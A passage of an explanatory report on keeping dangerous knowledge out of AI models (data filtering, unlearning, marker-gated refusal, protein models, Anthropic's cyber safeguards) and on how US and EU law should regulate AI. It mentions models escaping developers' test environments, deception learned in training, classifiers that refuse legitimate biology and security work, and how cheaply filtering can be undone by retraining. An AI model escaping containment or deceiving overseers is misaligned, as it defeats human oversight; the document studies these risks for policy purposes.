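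This method creates a removable part, which ordinary training does not. It also works when some of the data is badly labelled. In a first experiment, the team trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. Filtering out the Spanish stories quickly became less effective when a few of them were left unlabelled. With the new method, the unlabelled stories still mostly changed the reserved parameters, apparently because training on the labelled stories had already made those parameters the useful ones for Spanish. However, the model's English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

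For a more realistic test, the team trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared the new method with a weak filter, which left out only biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge with the new method than with either filter. The new method needed 6% more computation to reach the same general level.

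However, the new method was no harder to undo than strict filtering. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology to retrain their model to the level of an untreated one, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million for the weak one. Undoing an unlearning method applied after training took 13 million. The new method does let the model keep more of the neighbouring subjects. But the team removed biology as a whole, including everything a nurse or a farmer might ask about, and nobody has yet shown that the method can separate dangerous biology from the rest in a large model.

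### Training against a subject

A model trained without documents on a forbidden subject may still learn some of it from related material. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the removed documents to train the model away from the subject while it was learning everything else. The subject was medicine, chosen because even a small model can learn a measurable amount of it.

The researchers first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens in their training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, adjusting the parameters to make the model worse at predicting them. Other researchers had found that such reverse steps can wreck a finished model, but they did much less harm when mixed into the original training.

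The results below are for models of about one billion parameters. The first three columns show the increase in error on test questions compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text was needed to retrain each model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

| Method | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine | Retraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
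| Filtering single tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with reverse steps | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Reverse steps increased the retraining needed to restore the ability more than twentyfold compared with filtering alone. The increase was only about threefold in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, but it grew with each larger model, which is encouraging if the trend continues. Performance in biology fell more than under plain document filtering, but less than under the other two methods.

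But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 novels. The lead over token filtering in answering medical questions, as opposed to predicting medical papers, had also disappeared by the end of the retraining. Glarou and Jaggi have shown that developers can make a removed subject much harder to restore, but restoring one was very easy to begin with.

Each of these three studies used its own models, subject and definition of recovery, so the methods cannot be ranked by comparing token counts such as the 92 million for biology and the 2.09 million for medicine.

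### Does the result carry over to biology models?

Some of the more worrying models are trained on proteins rather than human language. Each protein is written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and the model learns to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, but somebody could misuse them to help design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' parameters.

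In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained ESM-2 models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their predictions of hidden amino acids in other proteins. In the largest model, filtering reduced agreement with laboratory measurements of mutations by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but did not reduce it across 186 non-viral sets.

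The filter became more selective as the models grew. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. The viral figure is an average, though, and the filter's effect was uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the lost skill, and the filter made almost no measurable difference for some other viral families.

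Retraining the largest model on the removed proteins undid the protection, restoring the model's performance for between $47 and $79 of computer time. Bigger models cost more to restore, but any laboratory could easily afford this. In a middle-sized model, retraining also made predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for somebody who already has the right text and knows how to use it. But the text itself can be expensive to produce. O'Brien and colleagues note that the stand-in questions and documents they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer experts. Filtering therefore protects best where good data on the subject are scarce. If the missing data are easy to get, an owner can restore the ability fairly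 easily.

### Keeping the knowledge and training the refusal

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that removal is the wrong goal. Facts that help someone make a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon, and a model that knows little about the subject is bad at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. The researchers trained models on the dangerous material but put a marker in front of it. The models learned to give a dangerous answer when the marker was present and to refuse the same question when it was absent. The company running the model never gives the public the marker.

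In the main 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, and accuracy on general and biological knowledge fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. A version trained only to refuse was safer, answering 1.9% of the dangerous questions correctly, but its accuracy on the legitimate ones dropped to 47.9% because it refused so many. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the marked version refused 33.

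The team also randomly varied how many of the dangerous answers used in training were correct. The more dangerous knowledge a model kept, the better it distinguished between questions to refuse and questions to answer, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). Lee and colleagues limit their proposal to models that stay on a company's servers. Anyone with the parameters would also have the dangerous knowledge, so the method would not protect open-weight models. It also still led to refusals of about a fifth of the ordinary virology questions, which would frustrate working virologists.

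### Claude Opus 5 and the skill of attacking software

The experiments so far have removed knowledge of a subject, but breaking into computers depends more on skill, much of it ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. They note that filtering out toxic language, which a model can produce without special knowledge, has sometimes made models easier to misuse.

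In April 2026, Anthropic said it had tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of its Opus 4.7 model, according to Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, says the company "intentionally avoided training" Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but that Opus 5 got much better at them anyway as its general ability rose.

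Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports the company's tests of the model and compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work at the time. The company ran these tests with its safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Full exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
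| Working exploits in 250 attempts on the Firefox browser's code | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, over repeated attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was clearly worse at exploiting them. One would expect this if finding flaws comes with general programming ability and exploiting them takes practice. That would be useful, because programmers need to find flaws to fix them but seldom need to write an exploit.

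But this was not a controlled test, which would have required Anthropic to train two copies of the same model, with cyber tasks in the training of only one. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, sold at different prices, and Mythos 5 may be better at exploits because it is better at long, difficult work. Keeping cyber tasks out of training is also a milder step than filtering, since Opus 5 still learned from text on the public internet, which includes material about security. The counts of 4 and 13, from about 830 starting points, are also small, although the Firefox result points the same way with larger numbers.

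The method looks less effective in the comparison with Opus 4.8. Anthropic avoided cyber training for both models, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131. General improvement outweighed whatever the policy held back within one generation. AISI had reached a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when, according to The Decoder, it saw cyberattack ability emerging increasingly as a by-product of progress in programming and working independently.

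AISI also tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. The early version of Opus 5 completed one of the attacks in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI builds these networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, which may explain why its results differ from Anthropic's. An attacker who can get in through a common weakness has less need to write a new exploit, so a model that is poor at writing exploits could still do a lot of damage.

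Any gap soon closed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model equalled or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cyber test in the document. If Anthropic again kept cyber tasks out of the training, general progress closed the gap in two months. If it included them, Opus 5.5 adds no evidence about whether leaving them out works. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the Mythos models had also improved further at finding flaws.

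An AI model therefore resembles a car in some abilities and a computer in others. A developer can leave out knowledge of a narrow subject, much as a carmaker can leave out a phone. Doing so somewhat damages the model's knowledge of related subjects, and little prevents a determined owner from putting the missing knowledge back. Skill at attacking software is more like a computer's ability to run spreadsheets, because it draws on the same programming ability that customers are paying for. Nobody has shown how to remove that skill without also losing the programming ability.

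### One model sold as two products

Anthropic left dangerous abilities in its strongest models and restricted who could use those abilities. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users, with one *System Card* (2026) covering both. They share the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, which are programs that check requests for dangerous subjects. If one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 can answer instead. The classifiers also cover distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

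Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version, and its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. In August, the company opened Mythos 5 to more corporate security teams and required people to review the work, according to Mboizi's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (2026).

The system card for Opus 5 describes a similar safeguard. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. The simple first check reduces the computation needed, much like the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*. Like other filters for rare misuse, it is likely to raise many false alarms.

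Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at the launch of Fable 5, and that some legitimate science and security work would go to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. If a biologist's question triggered a classifier, Opus 4.8 answered it, whatever the biologist's reason for asking.

Anthropic later relaxed some of its restrictions. It expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, partly because it now let everyone search source code for flaws. That figure covers both justified and unjustified interventions, so it doesn't measure how many were mistakes, but it suggests that the original restrictions affected a good deal of ordinary work. Anthropic continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers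 are more likely to work that way, though it admits that some people have innocent reasons to do so. Security professionals can apply for an exemption. From July, biology questions that Fable 5 would not answer went to Opus 5, so biologists lost less than before.

The restrictions then widened again. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a larger safety margin, which it called temporary, while it worked on reducing false alarms. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) presents these safeguards as the ones developed for the company's most capable models. Within a week, cyber restrictions had reached its mid-range model as well, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026). As cheaper models become more capable, more customers have to work under such restrictions.

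Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Doctorow's complaint about locked computers partly applies, since a company has to monitor all its users to stop the few who misuse the model. But customers never owned the model, so they have not lost control of a machine they bought.

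The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 works only while Anthropic keeps the model's parameters private. The restrictions that distinguish Fable 5 are in the classifiers around the model, so anyone who obtained the parameters alone would have something close to Mythos 5.

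## Should rules attach to the use, the model or the company?

A lawmaker worried about cyberattacks that use a model like the one behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could write a law that punishes people who misuse either product, sets requirements for the model both products share, or puts Anthropic under supervision. Each approach has serious supporters, and much of the American argument over AI law since 2023 has been about which to choose.

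### The electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, made the best-known case for regulating uses in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* compares a model to an electric motor, which somebody can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might stop the bombs, but people would lose their blenders too. The argument runs:

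1. Whether a model does harm depends on what people use it for.
2. Its developer cannot foresee or control most of those uses.
3. Lawmakers do know what they want from a particular use. Ng told a US Senate forum that medical devices should be safe, for example, and that loan software should not discriminate.
4. They should therefore write rules for uses and leave the models alone.

In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng praised an American ban on fake product reviews as an example of a good rule. A model cannot tell whether a request for help with a review comes from a real customer or a spammer, but a regulator can punish the spammer.

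Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), compared models to web browsers and word processors. He thought that if developers were liable for misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make such tools. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wrote that American lawmakers had left the basic protocols of the internet alone and held people responsible for how they used them. Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on development. *How should AI be regulated* (2025) points out that Ng also has a stake in several AI start-ups.

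Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are often sceptical of the AI industry, reach a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. Such an email is often an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could prevent phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all.

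They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, which are wrong however they are used. They originally included sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew this exception when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. They still think many developers are right to block all nude images, because blocking them harms honest users much less than blocking emails would.

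The main difficulty with regulating how AI is used is that criminals may ignore the rules. A hospital will probably obey a rule on medical AI, but someone planning to release a virus is already prepared to commit murder, so a rule against using AI to do it is unlikely to deter them. Punishing them afterwards would also do little for the victims.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers have to get past other people, who can prepare. Email services can filter messages, software companies can fix flaws, and firms that make custom DNA can screen orders. They call this resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), and argue that it helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They say restricting the best models would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only a few months behind.

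This is a good reply for phishing, since email filters have had decades to improve. It is less reassuring where defences don't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they doubt that the US government is good at the patient work resilience requires. A few more months to build defences could therefore be worth having, and they accept that testing models before release might give defenders some of that time.

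### Why a general model is hard to regulate directly

Wang and colleagues make a fuller legal case for regulating uses. AI systems built for hiring, lending or choosing tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person. They raise similar concerns about discrimination and privacy, so a single law can sensibly cover them. A general-purpose model can also help choose tenants, but people also use it to write children's stories, draft contracts and fix software. Those uses raise quite different concerns: unsuitable material for children, leaks of clients' secrets, and new security flaws.

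These uses have little in common except technical facts about the model, such as its size. Officials can measure those facts easily but learn very little from them about the danger of any one use. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for general models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Testing has the same problem, since a general model has no single task for an auditor to check. Testers mostly use benchmarks instead, standard sets of questions on subjects such as reasoning. These are often unlike the work people give the model, and the results can change with the wording of a request or a little extra training. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the answer depends partly on users and organisations the developer has never met. *Regulating autonomous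 and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank: a developer can document known biases in the training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between Frankfurt and London.

Courts would also struggle to decide who was responsible. In American law, the maker of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the maker played a substantial part in building it into the product. This works as long as a court can still distinguish the component from the rest of the product. But a firm that retrains a model alters the component itself, and a court would have to determine whose changes led to the harm. Wang and colleagues do not think this excuses the original developers, who are few and powerful and control what they release.

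They make three recommendations:

1. **Regulate uses and consequences in most cases.** Rules about a technique invite people to switch techniques. When European law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Those crops may be just as risky, or more so.
2. **Use technical measures only as a last resort.** Rules on use must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must exceed its costs.
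3. **Look at the whole risk chain, from a person's intention to the final harm.** A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and skill. Officials should find out which existing safeguards depend on those obstacles, and whether AI is removing them. Controls on dangerous materials, for example, would fail if AI found a way to make a weapon from uncontrolled ones.

In their second recommendation, Wang and colleagues concede quite a lot to people who want rules for models. They accept that catastrophic risks may justify acting before anyone has chosen a use, and suggest engineered pandemics as a possible case. They disagree with those people largely about how often the conditions for acting early are met.

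### Dangers that exist before anyone chooses a use

The main early case for regulating models came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. "Frontier" models here are highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous to the public. The argument for checking them before release has five steps:

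1. A model can acquire a dangerous ability in training without its developer expecting or noticing it.
2. People who want to misuse that ability will ignore rules on use.
3. Firms that build products on the model usually cannot find the problem or repair it.
4. Once copies of the model have spread, nobody can recall them.
5. Somebody therefore has to check the model before release, and the developer is in the best position to do it.

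Anderljung and colleagues had some evidence for the first and fourth steps. Some skills, such as unscrambling words, had appeared quite suddenly as models grew, although researchers disputed how suddenly. Users also discovered that asking a model to reason step by step could make it better at solving problems. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted copies online. The paper proposed safety standards, reports to the government, outside scrutiny before release and possibly licences.

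*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) develops the idea of licensing models by comparing them with aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, which all need official approval. Before starting to build a model, a developer would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model will be safe enough to release. But regulators can judge an aircraft or a drug against its intended purpose, such as the illness the drug is supposed to treat. A general model has no such purpose to judge it by, which was the problem Wang and colleagues identified.

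The main objection is that a developer does not know who will use the model or why. Anderljung and colleagues partly accept this, noting that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's email example.

Cullen O'Keefe, who also contributed to the 2023 paper, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them. The experiments on data filtering support this reply, because a model trained without data about a virus is unhelpful about it whatever the user's motives. They also showed a drawback, since honest biologists lose access to the same knowledge.

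*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) suggests a reason to divide responsibility between an AI model's developer and its customers. The developer often knows most about what the model can do, but may know nothing about a customer's contracts, local rules or approval procedures. It would make sense for developers to test for dangerous abilities and for a bank to decide which payments an AI system may approve.

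### Counting computation

A rule for dangerous models needs some way to pick them out, preferably before release. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. A common estimate is:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. A compute threshold is a total above which legal duties begin.

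Training computation is an attractive test for deciding which models to regulate because, as Caputo (2025) explains, regulators can track the resources a large training run needs, and the size of the run roughly predicts the model's capability. The burden also falls on big companies, which can best bear it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed computation only as an initial test and expected lawmakers to add others.

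*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism of thresholds based on training computation. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gave better answers when it spent longer on a question, so its ability depended partly on computation after training, which the usual thresholds do not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. Somebody could also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

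Even counting the computation used to train a model is difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computation that another model used to write training material, or that went into a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. If a model keeps learning after release, its total may keep growing indefinitely. Two states could adopt the same threshold but count differently, and so disagree about whether a model exceeded it.

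A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computation gets cheaper, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues give climate modelling as an example of a benign use that needs a lot of computation.

But Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that nobody has found a better technical measure of a model. A rule that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. A compute threshold avoids this, because a developer cannot lower a model's compute total by skipping tests.

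The criticisms therefore matter most if crossing the threshold has serious consequences. A rough measure would be a poor reason to ban a model, but it may be good enough for deciding who must run tests and report the results, since a mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork or misses a model that another rule might catch.

### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the biggest developers as organisations. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

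One argument for attaching rules to the company is that some serious risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might also have a skilled AI agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. A rule that required only separate assessments of each model would miss all of these risks.

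The other main argument for attaching rules to the company is that companies change more slowly than their products. Officials approve drugs one at a time because a drug already on the shelf rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does later. But a bank's bad decision can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so officials supervise banks continuously. An AI company that keeps changing its models and relies on them for its own work is more like a bank than a drugmaker.

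Supervising the company also avoids arguments about when an altered model becomes a new one. The law could require a company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training or running. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that unclear boundaries between a model and the system around it can leave some duties with the wrong firm and others with nobody. If one company is responsible for both the model and the system, its duties don't depend on where that boundary lies.

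Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise rules on use, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required assessments of AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that the bill's wording was so broad that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on use can therefore burden far more people than a rule for a handful of developers.

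A company might try to avoid company-level rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and with so few companies involved, an attempt would be easy to spot.

The objection that a small company could release a dangerous model is much harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach would still be necessary for the largest developers, but admit that for the rest "we do not have any very good answer". If dangerous abilities became widespread, they would favour investing heavily in protecting essential services, which is much the same as what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience.

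Support for binding rules on developers has grown since then, partly because voluntary promises have disappointed people. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the three leading developers had each weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in two years, with no outside standard to stop them. A proposal published by Lawfare would make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law. The proposal puts a government agency above the organisation and allows appeals to the courts, to prevent the companies from running it to suit themselves.

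### ESM3, a protein model outside all three

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and runs on the company's servers, with safety filters. Anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM3's abilities with seven steps an attacker would have to complete, from forming the intention to releasing a biological weapon. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, production and weaponisation. The paper offers no experiments to support this judgement, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the danger.

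Modest help at several steps can add up. For example, if a tool raised an attacker's chance of success at each of four independent steps from 50% to 70% (invented numbers), the chance of completing all four would rise from about 6% to 24%. But if the attacker had almost no chance of getting the laboratory work right, the overall chance would remain tiny.

The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties only to general-purpose models. ESM3 can do many different tasks, but all of them involve proteins, and the act does not specify whether that is general enough. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines base the judgment on whether a model can generate language and whether training it took more than 10^23 operations. "Language" here apparently means human language, which ESM3 does not produce. An annex to the act mentions biological sequences as a factor in judging systemic risk, but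 that factor applies only to models already classed as general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version of ESM3 passes the computation test, at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but that figure is probably for the largest version. The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data, so the formula above gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the guidelines' threshold. It would have had to go through its training data about 165 times to reach 1.07 × 10^24. The smallest version, which anyone can copy, therefore probably fails both tests.

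Other definitions of a dangerous model have the same gap. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition because they thought more targeted laws should cover such models.

Rules that attach to the company would not cover ESM3 either. EvolutionaryScale announced $142 million of funding when it launched the model, far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold of $1 billion a year. A company that spent more would also be exempt if it made only protein models, because their sample law covers work on AI with a range of abilities something like that of human thought.

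Rules on use work well for ESM3's lawful customers. A drug regulator can test a medicine designed with the model like any other medicine. But the authorities can't see an attacker who runs the model at home until the work requires materials or equipment. Screening DNA orders may help at that point, but it often works by looking for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, and a tool that designs new proteins could produce something that doesn't resemble them.

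EvolutionaryScale took a precaution with the model itself by leaving viruses and certain toxins out of the open version's training data. Experiments by Maiwald and colleagues on similar protein models suggest that leaving out such data helps, but that someone who has it could cheaply undo the precaution.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, or revise its guidelines to recognise generality within one field. Legislators could amend the act so that a model need not be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls, though these would not cover an attacker already inside the EU. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation together with new guidelines, because it would be quickest. An amendment would take longer but correct the underlying mistake,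 since a model can be dangerous without being general.

### What the motor and electricity comparisons leave out

A motor only turns a shaft, so a person who wants to build a guided bomb still needs explosives, a guidance system and a lot of knowledge. A language model can supply some of that knowledge, and turning the model into an application may take no more than a paragraph of instructions. Ng's argument depends on the distinction between technology and application, which is much less clear for a model than for a motor.

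Ng also imagined a law that made motor manufacturers liable for any harmful use. The final version of SB 1047 was milder. It required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Ng's motor analogy is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to run tests.

A motor manufacturer does not see how a motor is used after selling it, but a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can look for patterns that a single request would not reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important advantage of closed models, and think that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse.

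The most important difference is that some AI systems choose their own actions. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes new regulation, acknowledged in 2026 that loss-of-control risks were real, and mentioned recent incidents in which models escaped from their developers' test environments. A rule for customers could not have prevented those escapes, because the companies were still using the models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that if a model learned in training to deceive people, its users would probably be unable to detect this and might be the victims.

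Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they note that factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect AI to spread slowly too, which would give institutions time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that forecast. The forecast may be right about ordinary businesses, but Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in their 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change.

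They also called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developer's intentions, a speculative risk. They expected companies to catch unreliable systems in minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. The escapes are some evidence against this view, because a test is a poor safeguard if the model can get out of it. But the companies discovered the problem before anything catastrophic happened, so the incidents do not refute that view.

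The example of electricity also partly supports rules that apply regardless of use. Electrical codes apply to a building's wiring whatever the occupants do with the power. A rule that developers must keep their models secure, and contain them during tests, would work the same way, because an inspector could check compliance without knowing what anyone planned to use the model for.

### Where the camps agree

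Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides support transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They generally want rules on use, but make an exception for transparency about development. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think some disclosure by large developers is justified, and Anderljung and colleagues treat it as a basic part of any regulatory system. Nobody in these camps wants to drop the existing rules on medical devices or lending when a product contains AI.

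Perault is harder to satisfy because he opposes putting any legal burden on development. But his main complaint is that start-ups cannot afford the lawyers, and a law that applied only to companies spending at least $1 billion a year would spare nearly all of them. The largest companies have accepted that some federal law is coming. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for one, according to ARI (2026).

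The main disagreement is over whether officials should be able to block a model's release. Anderljung and colleagues were willing to consider licences. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government with that power would keep extending it, first to open-weight models and then to what researchers may publish, and they ask its supporters to say in advance where they would stop extending it.

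## How European and American law treats general-purpose AI

The European Union's draft law at first covered only uses of AI, and rules on models were added before it was passed. The United States began with rules on models, under a presidential order that lasted less than 15 months, and has since left most of the lawmaking to the states. In June 2026 the US government also tried using export control, a much older tool, on two models that had been on sale for less than two weeks.

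### A product law meets GPT-3

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which it based on product-safety law. The draft banned a few practices outright and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose. A company selling software to mark exams or choose job applicants would have had to document the training data, test the software's accuracy and ensure a person could overrule it, while one selling a spam filter would have had almost no obligations.

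OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, ten months before the draft AI Act was published. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) uses it to show a gap in the draft. An employer could ask GPT-3 to rank job applicants, but OpenAI had not designed or advertised it for that, so the draft treated the model much like a spam filter.

Boine and Rolnick think officials had an older kind of AI in mind. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals. By 2021 its definition covered software that works towards "human-defined objectives". The AI scandals of those years mostly involved statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists found it was biased against black defendants. COMPAS has one purpose, and people worried mainly about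 its data and error rates, so a law about purposes and data suits it well.

This account of why the draft looked as it did is plausible, although it infers what officials were thinking from the definitions they wrote. The Commission had also set out its approach in a policy paper in February 2020, four months before GPT-3 existed, but it had ten months after GPT-3 appeared to change course before publishing the draft.

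### Three attempts to fit general models in

Slovenia proposed the first fix in late 2021, while it chaired the negotiations between member governments. Under its Article 52a, a company would have had no duties merely for releasing a general-purpose system. Whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would have become its provider and taken on all the duties. Andrew Ng later recommended a similar approach. Its obvious weakness was that a small recruitment firm building a product on GPT-3 would have had to document training data it had never seen, while OpenAI, which had the data, would have had no duties.

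By December 2022 the governments had moved the other way. Their Article 4b applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had adapted those requirements to such systems. Almost any language model could help to choose job applicants, so in principle nearly all of them would have qualified. But another article exempted providers that ruled out every high-risk use in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. The rules therefore depended on intended purpose again, which a provider could now define by listing the uses it excluded.

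Boine and Rolnick date the lawmakers' change of mind to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the release cannot fully explain it. Slovenia's draft was a year older, and the governments agreed on Article 4b within a week of the release, after months of work. ChatGPT influenced the European Parliament more than it did the governments. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) report in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and surprised EU legislators.

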